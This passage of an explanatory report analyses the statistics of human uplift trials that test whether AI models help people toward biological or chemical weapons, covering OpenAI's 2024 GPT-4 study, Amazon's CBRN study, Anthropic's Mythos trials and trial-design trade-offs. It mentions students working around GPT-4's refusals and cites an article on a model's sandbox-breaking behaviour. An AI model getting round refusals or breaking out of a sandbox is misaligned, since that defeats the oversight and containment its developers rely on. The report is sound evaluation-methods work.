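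Needless restrictions hinder people with good reasons to use the model. The models in Active Site's trial helped novices grow cells about six days sooner, and a student in a teaching laboratory would value that help. Safeguards that block it would hinder honest users every day, whereas attackers are rare. A rule-out requirement would also be hardest on small developers, who may be unable to pay for hundreds of participants.

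For a given number of participants, reducing one error increases the other. Suppose the margin is 10 points, the control rate is 6.6% and the model gives no uplift. A trial with 106 people per group has a 5% chance of clearing a model at the margin and a 10% chance of failing to clear this harmless one. If the developer cuts the first risk to 1% without recruiting anyone else, the second rises to 27%. Keeping it at 10% would take 161 people per group. (Normal approximation throughout.)

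The error rates should depend on what the developer will do with the answer. A filter for one narrow topic is easy to add and to undo, so fairly weak evidence of uplift is enough to justify it. Removing a model's safeguards warrants a test that rules out the uplift of concern at the 2.5% or even 1% level. So does publishing its weights, the numbers that define the model, because the developer can't take them back once people have copied them. The argument about needless restrictions is strongest when a developer would hold back a whole model because one small trial was inconclusive.

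### What Active Site's result rules out

Active Site's risk ratio for finishing all three core tasks was 0.79, with an upper 95% limit of 2.62, or 6.9 percentage points when expressed as a difference. The pooled risk ratio for a typical task was 1.42, also with an upper limit of 2.62. The limits match by coincidence, since the first is based on nine finishers and the second on a statistical model of all five tasks.

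| Margin | All three core tasks | Typical task (pooled) |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 2.8-fold | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Twofold | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| 1.5-fold | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| 15 points | Ruled out | No estimate in points |
| 10 points | Ruled out | No estimate in points |
| 6.6 points | Not ruled out | No estimate in points |

This result would partly reassure a developer worried about a tripling, but not one worried about a doubling. Hong and colleagues interpret the pooled estimate similarly. They say it excludes effects above about 2.6-fold, but warn that it isn't very informative because so few people finished the main sequence. The interval doesn't rule out a doubling, so the abstract's statement that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is slightly too strong if a doubling counts as substantial.

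The result in the 6.6-point row depends on the error rate. A one-sided 5% test uses the upper end of the 90% interval, which is about 5.4 points by the method that reproduces the published limits, so it would rule out an uplift of 6.6 points. The corresponding limit on the ratio is about 2.2, so the same test would not rule out a doubling, even though doubling 6.6% adds 6.6 points. Planners who hadn't chosen between the two measures, or between 5% and 2.5%, could report either that the trial ruled out this uplift or that it didn't.

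The result in the 2.8-fold row is fragile. If one more person with the models had finished, the upper limit on the ratio would have risen to about 3.1. The comparison is also loose, because Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 applied to scores on written plans.

The pooled estimate is less sensitive to one person's luck, but it comes from an after-the-fact analysis and describes the average task, while an attacker has to get past the hardest one. If the estimate's uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures, there is about a 13% chance that the true ratio is above 2 and a 41% chance that it is above 1.5. Decision-makers should see these figures before deciding whether to accept a 13% chance that the ratio is above 2.

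The upper limits in percentage points are less reassuring than they look, because the task was so hard. If nobody in either group had finished, the upper limit would have been under 4 points, and the trial would have excluded a 10-point uplift even though it showed nothing about the models. For growing cells, where more than half of the control group succeeded, the upper limit was about 26 points (90% interval, normal approximation). A margin in points should therefore come with a minimum number of control successes. A margin stated as a ratio already has this protection, because the ratio has no upper limit when no controls succeed.

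All of these limits apply to mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### The argument over OpenAI's 2024 study

The best-known dispute about a null result began in January 2024 with OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also got GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The experts got a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students got the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

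All participants completed five written research tasks about different stages of making a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift", which was not large enough to be conclusive.

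None of the differences that OpenAI measured was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate among all the tests that researchers run. Without a correction, 20 tests of a useless drug will probably produce at least one result in which it appears to work. OpenAI compared five outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 tests. If it divided by all 50, each result needed a *p*-value below 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that outcome and made no correction.

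Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, based his critique on that footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for studies that search many comparisons for any significant result, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, correcting for dozens of other comparisons had hidden an effect that ought to worry people. He added that 25 people per group could never prove that there was no effect. In March, Walsh repeated the point about the correction. He thought that OpenAI's conclusion might also be an overstatement because the study tested access to information and not the making of a threat.

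Marcus was right about the main test, though choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would have been a problem too. He proposed a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks and compared this to flipping five coins and getting all tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the stronger ones happened to be assigned to the GPT-4 group, all five results would tend to favor GPT-4.

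He also pointed to one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. That is a fourfold gain, but a gap at least this large in GPT-4's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time (Fisher's one-sided test). The 90% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 28, so the result provides little evidence of danger and no evidence of safety.

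OpenAI itself acknowledged many of these problems. It wrote that the study could detect only very large effects and that, in this field, missing a real effect may be far more harmful than raising a false alarm. McCaslin and colleagues later recommended this kind of disclosure, reporting what an uplift study does and doesn't have the power to show. OpenAI also said that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

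OpenAI used an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a "threshold for increased concern", reasoning that only a 10 shows complete success but that scores close to it are worrying too. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, though the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI did not say how many more people would have to reach 8 before it acted. Without that number, people could call the same increase either mild or alarming.

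If OpenAI had fixed a margin beforehand, the correction would hardly have mattered. If the footnote refers to the experts' 0.88-point gain and the same one-sided 5% test, the 90% interval for that gain must start above zero and, because it is symmetrical, can't extend beyond about 1.8 points. With a margin of 2 points, OpenAI could have said that GPT-4 helped experts, but by less than the level of concern. If the margin had been half a point, the estimate alone would have exceeded it. Either way, the argument would have been about which margin was right, which is a question more for biosecurity specialists and decision-makers than for statisticians.

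A rule-out test also needs no Bonferroni correction when a model has to pass on every task. The chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model stays at or below 5%, because the model would have to pass even on a task where it is dangerous. The correction made GPT-4 look safer in OpenAI's published analysis, but in a rule-out test it would have widened the intervals and made the study less reassuring.

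If OpenAI had set a margin based on the score of 8, it would have seen how small its study was. Suppose it had decided to act if GPT-4 raised the share of experts scoring at least 8 on a task by 10 percentage points. If 4% of the control group scored that high, OpenAI would have needed 66 experts per group to rule out such an increase, even if GPT-4 gave no help (one-sided 5% test, 90% power, normal approximation). With 25 per group, the smallest margin it could have ruled out with the same power was about 16 points. OpenAI could have calculated this before recruiting anyone, given a pilot estimate of the control group's rate.

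### Amazon's two conditions

In a much larger study, Amazon came closer to setting a margin. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, with or without an unreleased model. One group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model, so the study measured both writing from scratch and revising.

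The researchers decided in advance to declare "material uplift" only if some measure of plan quality rose significantly after a Bonferroni correction and by at least 10% of its scale, in both kinds of comparison. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon responded with extra training and updated content filters, then retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

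Adding a minimum size improved on significance alone, but Gupta and colleagues applied it to the observed uplift rather than the upper limit. If the true uplift on some measure is exactly 10% of the scale, the observed uplift will fall short of 10% about half the time, however many people take part. All these conditions protect against false alarms, but requiring the same result in both comparisons, on top of the correction, makes a miss even more likely.

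A rule-out test on the same data would leave some results inconclusive. The biological part of the study compared 49 plans written with the model from the start against 90 written without it. If scores on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 (an illustrative figure), the upper confidence limit would be below 10 points only when the observed gap between the groups was below about 4. For a gap between 4 and 10 points, Amazon's rule gives "no material uplift", but a rule-out test could not exclude an uplift of 10 points.

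## What trials with few experts can show, and how to get more from them

Amazon could recruit 527 people because it wanted non-experts. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns how much a model helps a team of trained scientists, and the trials behind the company's recent decisions on it had 2 to 12 people or teams per group. Trials this small can reveal a very large uplift or show that success isn't common, but they usually miss a moderate uplift. A better design can reduce the number of experts needed by 80% or more, though each expert has to do more and the design introduces other sources of error.

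Unless stated otherwise, the calculations in this section assume a one-sided 5% test, 80% power and the normal approximation, which is slightly optimistic for groups this small.

### Why experts are scarce

Researchers cannot recruit a weapons programme's scientists for a trial, so they use substitutes. Paskov and colleagues warn that these substitutes differ from real attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints.

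Even the stand-ins are hard to recruit. One practitioner who studied AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Anthropic's trials give each biologist up to 16 hours of work.

Some specialisms are also tiny. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 specialists in uplift studies, and 16 agreed to an interview of about an hour. If a scientific specialism had 300 members worldwide (an illustrative figure) and the same share agreed to a two-day trial, researchers would have about 90 participants, fewer than the 100 (two groups of 50) they need to detect an uplift of half a standard deviation.

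Security makes the shortage of experts worse. A developer can't simply advertise for volunteers, because expert trials often use a model without its safeguards and the plans that participants write could be dangerous. Secrecy also makes it hard to combine results from different teams. Three of the 16 studies in the interviews were not expected to be published, and one interviewee complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week.

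Some researchers recruit a smaller, more uniform group. If this halves the spread of scores, detecting the same gain in points takes only a quarter as many people. But the result then applies to a narrower set of experts, who may not resemble the ones an attacker could hire.

### The Mythos Preview trials

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a decision rule for each of its three main sources of human evidence.

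| Evidence | Participants | What would count as notable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol-writing trial | PhD-level biologists: 6 with the internet only, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview | The Mythos Preview group averages fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 |
| Scenario trial | 10 PhD-level biologists with Mythos Preview | One plan that is credible, owes a lot to the model and stands out from earlier models' results | No such plan |
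| Expert panel | More than a dozen specialists | At least a third of the panel, and at least three people, give the top grade for uplift | Nobody gave it |

In the first trial, participants wrote a full protocol for a demanding but published virology procedure. A critical failure is a mistake that would make the whole procedure fail. The smallest uplift that such a trial can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is:

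$$d=(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_C}+\frac{1}{n_M}}$$

Here *n*<sub>C</sub> and *n*<sub>M</sub> are the numbers of people without and with the model. With groups of 6 and 12, the square root is 0.5 and the two *z* values add up to 2.49, so the minimum detectable uplift is about 1.2 standard deviations. With two groups of ten, it is about 1.1. If the true uplift were half a standard deviation, a trial with groups of 6 and 12 would detect it only 26% of the time.

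Having only six controls is the main limit on what the trial can detect. Even with an unlimited number of biologists using Mythos Preview, the minimum detectable uplift would be about 1.0 standard deviation.

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the controls. This is good evidence of some uplift, but it doesn't reliably show how large the uplift is. With this many participants, the gap between groups has to exceed 0.82 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true uplift were 0.5 standard deviations, any significant result would overestimate it by at least 65%.

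The averages for the older models show how noisy these groups are. People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. Opus 4.6 may be worse at this task, but the gap could also come from chance or from the schedule, since the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 (an illustrative figure), chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.9.

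Twelve people were enough to apply Anthropic's own rule because the result was so far from the threshold. The best protocol had two critical failures and all but two protocols had at least four, so the standard deviation can't have been much more than 2.5. The lower 95% confidence limit on the average is then at least 3.0, well above the threshold of 1.8.

It is harder to say whether 1.8 is the right bar. One critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, so the important figure is how many people make none. If the 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent (a simplification), an average of 1.8 means that about 15% of biologists would write a protocol without any. With an average of 4.3, fewer than 1% would. A developer worried about 5% of biologists writing such a protocol would need to set the bar at about 2.8. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be difficult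 to carry out.

The scenario trial tested whether any of ten biologists could produce a credible plan for a catastrophe. The next table shows how often a group of ten would include at least one success, and how many people researchers would need for a 95% chance of seeing one.

| True share of experts who would succeed (illustrative) | Chance of a success among 10 | People needed for a 95% chance |
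|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 25% | 94% | 11 |

Nobody succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the exact one-sided 95% limit). The trial makes it unlikely that a third of such biologists could do this with the model's help, but a tenth still might. Even a tenth would be alarming, because a real attack needs only one capable team.

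A rule that treats one success as enough can also give false alarms. If graders wrongly credited 2% of plans, ten plans would trigger the rule 18% of the time. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial. Graders judged how much the model had contributed to each plan, which is much harder than comparing plans written with and without the model.

The panel gave more reassurance than its size suggests. It had at least 13 members and none gave the top grade, which puts the upper limit on the share of such specialists who would give it at about 21%, below the one-third threshold. This treats the panel as a random sample of specialists, which it wasn't. But a panel this size is unreliable for a borderline model. If exactly a third of all specialists would give the top grade, a panel of 15 would trigger the rule only 60% of the time.

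The panel rule also averages over fields, while the CB-2 threshold is about replacing one of a small number of specialists. A model could match the best people in one narrow field without getting the top grade from anyone else on the panel. Only two chemical weapons experts took part in the tests, so they could not have met the minimum of three even if both had given the top grade.

### What Anthropic did with later models

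In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 described even smaller trials. Anthropic had seven chemists work with the model and three with only the internet. The card reports significant uplift, but a trial of that size can reliably detect only an uplift of at least about 1.7 standard deviations. If one control participant scores unusually low, the control average also falls by a third of that shortfall.

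Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, also wrote catastrophic scenarios. Every plan had critical gaps. Putting a skilled user on each team reduces the risk that the model looks weak because scientists don't know how to use it. But grouping 15 people into teams gives only five results, and no successes in five attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%.

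In a harmless exercise, pairs made up of a biologist and an expert in language models planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest single piece of evidence that the model might reach CB-2.

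If all six pairs had been equally good, generalist pairs would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. Every pair also had the model, so the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. A comparison of three pairs against three can reliably detect only a gap of about 2 standard deviations or more, so failing to find the specialists ahead is weak evidence that they had lost their advantage. Still, Anthropic treated this inconclusive result as a warning rather than reassurance. It judged Mythos 5 to be close to the threshold but below it, and restricted access to the model's advanced biology capabilities anyway.

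A few months later, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, and this time the specialists came out slightly ahead. With only two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs, both specialist pairs would beat every generalist pair 10% of the time by chance, so no ranking could have been significant at the 5% level. The two exercises can't show whether Mythos 5.1 is less able to replace specialists than Mythos 5.

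Ratings from a few experts can also differ widely. Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a grade of 3 out of 4, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The median is 3 and the average is 2, and replacing one reviewer could have changed either. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2, mostly because of weaknesses that reviewers described, such as poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch.

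*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that system card, accepts the conclusion as probably true because the bar is so high, but objects that the tests for CB-2 have drifted from formal ones to "largely vibe checks" because models keep getting top marks on the formal ones. The Mythos 5 card supports this complaint, since it gives numerical benchmarks for the automated tests but none for the human trials. Anthropic had published benchmarks for Mythos Preview's human trials two months earlier.

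Expert opinion is still valuable, because a specialist can find a fatal flaw in a plan that a score might hide. But readers can't tell what the experts would have had to report for Anthropic to reach the opposite conclusion. A written rule for reaching that conclusion requires no extra participants, so a shortage of experts is no reason to leave it out.

More outside testing would also help, because a second team could recruit different experts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside organisations tested the next model before its November release. The article doesn't say whether they tested its biology capabilities.

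### Testing each expert with and without the model

Experts differ a great deal. A biologist three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology both count as experts, and in a small trial the luck of who lands in which group can swamp the uplift. In a crossover trial, each person does one task with the model and another without it, so researchers compare people with themselves. The number of people needed is:

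$$N=\frac{2(1-\rho)(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the target uplift in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. A high correlation means people who do well on one task also do well on the other. For a target uplift of half a standard deviation and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 2 × 0.4 × 6.18 / 0.25, or 20 people. A trial with two separate groups would need 100 people in total.

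| Design | Correlation | People | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | Not used | 100 | 100 |
| Crossover | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Crossover | 0.3 | 35 | 70 |
| Crossover | 0.6 | 20 | 40 |
| Crossover | 0.8 | 10 | 20 |

If each person's results under the two conditions are uncorrelated, a crossover design halves the number of people but not the total work, because each person does twice as much. A positive correlation reduces the total work, but planners rarely know how strong it is. A pilot with ten people that found a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.9. If planners recruited 20 people based on that estimate and the true correlation was 0.3, their power would fall from 80% to about 60%.

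By symmetry, a trial of 20 people would also have an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of half a standard deviation if the model gave none. A 90% chance would require 28 people.

The main danger is carry-over, where the first session affects the second. A drug usually leaves a patient's body after a few weeks, but an expert can't unlearn what a model has taught them. Suppose people score 50 without the model and 60 with it, everyone gains 5 points from practice by the second session, and people who used the model first keep 4 points of what they learned from it. (All these figures are illustrative.)

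| Order | First session | Second session | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Model second | 50 | 65 | 15 |

The two apparent uplifts average 8 points, although the true uplift is 10. Practice does not contribute to this error, because half the participants use the model first and half use it second, so the 5 points gained from practice cancel out. If everyone had used the model second, the apparent uplift would have been 15 points.

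Carry-over of this kind hides uplift, which is the more dangerous error in a misuse trial. Carry-over is also hard to detect. With ten people in each order and a correlation of 0.6, the usual check would reliably find only a carry-over effect of about 2 standard deviations or more, four times the uplift the trial was designed to detect. Researchers can analyze the first session alone, which carry-over can't affect, but that leaves two groups of ten and a minimum detectable uplift of 1.1 standard deviations.

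Using two different tasks reduces carry-over, but the tasks may not be equally hard. If everyone does the harder one without the model, the difference in difficulty looks like uplift. Researchers can avoid this by randomly choosing which task each person does with the model and which task they do first. This gives four combinations, so a trial of 20 people would have five in each. An expert may also specialise in one of the tasks, so both should be about equally far from what participants normally do.

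### When people avoid working without AI

In a 2025 trial, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, used within-person randomisation to study experienced open-source programmers. Each programmer supplied tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Programmers took about 20% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

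METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that programmers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and that new recruits finished 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Neither result clearly shows a benefit, and METR considers the data unreliable evidence.

The intervals don't account for the most serious problem, which is that some programmers and tasks never entered the experiment. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions work that programmers held back because they expected AI to speed it up. METR says the benefit could be much higher for the missing people and tasks.

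Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would then save 25% of the total time. If the programmer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find a saving of only 14%, however carefully it randomises the remaining seven. (These figures are illustrative.)

A misuse trial can avoid part of this problem because researchers set the tasks. But an expert who relies on AI every day may refuse to spend two days without it, or put in less effort during the session without it. Researchers should record who declines and why. They could also pay participants only after both sessions, although people who don't want to work without AI might then refuse to join.

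Many programmers also started running several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to measure. The same problem would arise if an expert worked on something else while the model searched the literature. For this kind of work, it's safer to fix the time available and score what people produce.

### More tasks and better information about skill

Researchers can also give each person more tasks. In the crossover trial with a correlation of 0.6, ten people who each did two tasks with the model and two without it would be as informative as 20 people who did one of each. Both designs take 40 tasks in total, so using fewer people helps when experts are rare but willing to give more time. At 16 hours per task, each of the ten would work 64 hours.

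This calculation assumes that the model helps everyone equally. If it helps some experts far more than others, extra tasks can't correct for an unrepresentative group. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts.

If a crossover trial isn't practical, researchers can test participants' skill beforehand and adjust the final scores for it. The fraction of variance this removes is the square of the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.6 removes 36%, so the trial needs 32 people per group instead of 50. Years of experience are easier to collect but probably predict performance less well, and with a correlation of 0.3, the trial would still need about 45 per group.

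Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggest taking prior experience into account when assigning people to groups. If four of 20 experts are much stronger than the rest, simple randomisation has a 29% chance of putting at least three of those four in the model group. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning two of them to each group.

### Graded outcomes and the Los Alamos pilot

A trial needs fewer experts if researchers score each person's work instead of recording only a pass or fail. If the model raises scores by half a standard deviation, a trial that compares average scores needs 50 people per group. A trial that compares pass rates needs 81 per group when half the controls pass, and 120 when 10% do. These figures assume that scores are roughly bell-shaped, and the score has to reflect progress towards the real goal.

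The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, shows how much a trial's result can depend on the definition of success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the pilot, in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day exercise with harmless materials. Although the participants were novices, the trial had the same problem as an expert trial because each group had only five people.

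On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. That is an uplift of 40 percentage points, but a gap at least this large would occur 26% of the time if ChatGPT made no difference (Fisher's one-sided test). One of the three who finished with ChatGPT failed the final laboratory check, so the uplift falls to 20 points if success means passing that check.

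The results for both attempts together are even less clear. According to the paper's text, one more control participant succeeded on the second attempt, but its table shows two completing the exercise, one of whom failed the final check. This discrepancy over one person changes the control group's success rate by 20 percentage points, compared with one point in a trial with 100 people per group.

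With five people per group, a difference is statistically significant on Fisher's test only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, the pilot would have detected the uplift only about 14% of the time.

The paper recommends dividing the task into independent segments, so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. The pilot collected only 23 of a possible 30 daily results on the first attempt because of early failures, and just one control participant reached the third day. In a segmented trial, all ten people would have attempted every stage. However, researchers would have to supply correct materials at the start of each stage, so they could no longer observe whether anyone can complete the whole sequence unaided.

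The paper also offers a rule of thumb for sample size, which is one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the model group should have at least 100 people. But the trial measures how often different people succeed, and one attacker's persistence doesn't determine that. Even if 1% of people would succeed, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

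Graded scores require people to do the grading, and differences between graders increase the number of participants a trial needs. If, for illustration, these differences account for 40% of the variation in scores, a trial with one grader per plan needs 83 people per group, instead of the 50 it would need if graders scored identically. Averaging three graders' scores reduces this to 61. The graders in an expert trial are usually scarce specialists too, but reading a plan takes far less time than writing one.

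### Borrowing from earlier trials

Researchers can also reuse earlier results by building them into the starting assumptions of a Bayesian analysis, with less weight if conditions have changed.

Anthropic could have done this in its protocol trial, which had only six new controls, by adding the 11 controls from its earlier Opus 4.5 trial. That would reduce the minimum detectable uplift from 1.2 standard deviations to 0.9, or to 1.0 if each earlier control counted as half a person.

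The earlier controls had the extra day, though. If that helped them avoid an average of one critical failure each, combining the two control groups at full weight would understate the uplift by about 0.6 failures. Old controls are most useful when developers keep the task, time limit and grading the same across trials, and publish enough detail for others to check.

Borrowing an estimate of the uplift itself is much riskier. Suppose, for illustration, that earlier models gave no uplift, so researchers start with an estimate of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. A new trial with groups of 6 and 12 people then finds an uplift of 1.0 standard deviation. The Bayesian estimate would be only 0.26, with an upper 95% limit of 0.7, because the analysis gives more weight to the earlier models' results than to the new ones. A developer could then claim to have ruled out any uplift above 0.7, even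 though its own trial found 1.0. If a new model might be much more capable than earlier ones, researchers should borrow only the control results.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Researchers can check the results partway through a trial and stop without testing more experts if the uplift is already obvious, provided they set the stopping rule beforehand. If they run the usual 5% significance test halfway through and again at the end, the false-alarm rate rises to about 8%.

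A common solution is to require much stronger evidence at the first check. With two checks, the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5% if the observed uplift must exceed 2.37 standard errors halfway through or 1.68 at the end. In the 20-person crossover trial, researchers would stop after ten people about 88% of the time if the true uplift was one standard deviation, and about 27% of the time if it was half that. The calculation is rough with so few people.

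Stopping early because there is no sign of uplift needs a separate rule. A concerning uplift may not be visible after ten people, so researchers should stop for this reason only if the upper confidence limit is already below the rule-out margin. They also need a stricter confidence level than in a trial with one analysis, because two analyses give them two chances to wrongly rule out a concerning uplift.

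A stopping rule would have suited Anthropic's scenario trial particularly well. Researchers could have tested biologists one at a time until someone produced a credible plan, up to a maximum of 29, instead of testing exactly ten. If a tenth of such biologists could succeed, the trial would have had a 95% chance of finding one, instead of 65%, and would still have needed only about ten people on average. Testing people in sequence takes longer, which is difficult when a release date is near. The rule also saves no experts when testing the safest models, because all 29 have to take part if the model can't help anyone succeed.

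## Weighing more participants against a wrong decision

A better design lets a trial use fewer people, but the trial may still cost more than a developer wants to spend. Whether a larger trial is worth the price depends on what each participant costs, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and what the developer could do without a trial.

### What a trial costs

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants, according to Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run it. For comparison, he puts the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The trial also took four people more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval, recruit participants and run the study. Righetti thinks the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations.

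Righetti also says most of the costs are fixed, so an extra participant should cost less than the average. If 80% of the $1.9 million was fixed (an illustrative share), each additional novice would have cost about $2,500. Enrolling the 618 people needed to detect a 10-point uplift would then have cost about $3.1 million in total, compared with $7.7 million at the average cost per participant. The lower figure is probably too low, because Active Site already needed a morning and an afternoon session to fit everyone into its laboratory. Righetti's example of a cheap addition is another AI model for the same participants to use, rather than more participants.

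Published pay rates for experts are rare. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reports paying 12 doctoral-level social scientists $40 each for a session of about 70 minutes, or roughly $34 an hour. McCaslin and colleagues use $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200, in an invented example of a good model report. For the 16 hours that Anthropic gives its biologists, those rates come to about $550 and $3,200 before any bonus. Biologists might charge more for sensitive work, but pay would probably still be a small part of the $20,000 per expert assumed in the calculations below. The rest would cover recruitment, vetting, security and grading.

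Recruitment can take a lot of work even when participants don't have to be experts. For Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. They checked each registration by hand and ended up with 527 usable red teams, which played the attackers, after about 13 invitations per team. If recruiting each expert also took 13 invitations (an illustrative figure), a trial with 50 experts would require inviting 650 people, which is more people than some specialisms have.

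Higher pay would attract more people, but it has drawbacks. McCaslin and colleagues recommend bonuses because real attackers may be highly motivated, but warn that they also give participants a reason to cheat. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* adds that payment shouldn't be large enough to be coercive.

### Fitting the effect to the budget

When the budget determines the number of participants, planners may be tempted to raise the "effect of concern" until the formula gives a sample size they can afford. Schulz and Grimes (2005) called this the "sample size samba" in a *Lancet* article.

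Suppose a developer has $520,000, enough for 26 experts. Its biosecurity advisers are worried about an uplift of half a standard deviation, which would take 100 experts to detect (one-sided 5% test, 80% power, normal approximation). The developer instead sets the uplift of concern at one standard deviation, which 26 experts are enough to detect. It can now state 80% power in its plan, but the trial has only a 36% chance of detecting the uplift that worried the advisers.

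Planners can get the same result by changing the assumed spread of scores. If the advisers are worried about a gain of 10 points and scores have a standard deviation of 20, the target is half a standard deviation. Assuming a standard deviation of 10 doubles the target to one standard deviation, even though it is still 10 points.

A reader can check whether the budget determined the level of concern by putting the sample size and power back into the formula and solving for the effect. If the answer matches the stated level, and the plan doesn't explain why that level would be harmful, the budget probably came first. Earlier documents can help too, such as the funding proposal, the ethics application or the plan for the developer's previous trial. If the level of concern has doubled since then and the capability threshold hasn't changed, the developer should explain why. A reader can also ask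 whether the developer would have chosen a lower level with twice the money, which would mean the level was based on the budget rather than the danger.

An honest plan would state how many participants the developer can afford, the minimum uplift a trial of that size can detect, and the gap between that uplift and the level of concern. With the 26 experts the developer can afford in this example, the minimum detectable uplift is about 1.0 standard deviation, while the level of concern is 0.5. Funders can then see that closing the gap would take 74 more experts, at a cost of $1.48 million.

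### Sample size as a decision

Planners can choose a sample size by comparing the cost of more participants with the harm a larger trial would prevent, instead of using a conventional power level. Economists call this value of information. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) explains how it applies to medical trials. Each extra patient reduces the chance of a wrong decision by less than the one before. The best sample size is where the expected benefit of one more patient equals the cost.

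For a misuse trial with equal groups, a simple version of the calculation is:

$$\text{expected cost}=2nc+\pi L\,\Phi\!\left(1.645-d\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

*n* is the number of experts per group and *c* is the cost per expert. The prior, π, is the estimated chance, before the trial, that the model gives a concerning uplift. *d* is the size of that uplift in standard deviations, and *L* is the loss from missing it. Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a value, so the last part of the formula is the chance of a miss in a one-sided 5% test.

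Suppose the model has a 20% chance of giving an uplift of 0.8 standard deviations and an 80% chance of giving none. Each expert costs $20,000, and the developer releases the model without stronger safeguards unless the trial shows significant uplift. The table uses the normal approximation, and all the inputs are illustrative.

| Experts per group | Cost of the trial | Chance of a miss | Total expected cost if a miss costs $10 million | Total expected cost if a miss costs $100 million |
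|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial, model released | $0 | 100% | $2.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 10 | $0.4 million | 44% | $1.3 million | $9.3 million |
| 18 | $0.72 million | 23% | $1.17 million | $5.2 million |
| 25 | $1.0 million | 12% | $1.24 million | $3.4 million |
| 43 | $1.72 million | 2% | $1.8 million | $2.1 million |
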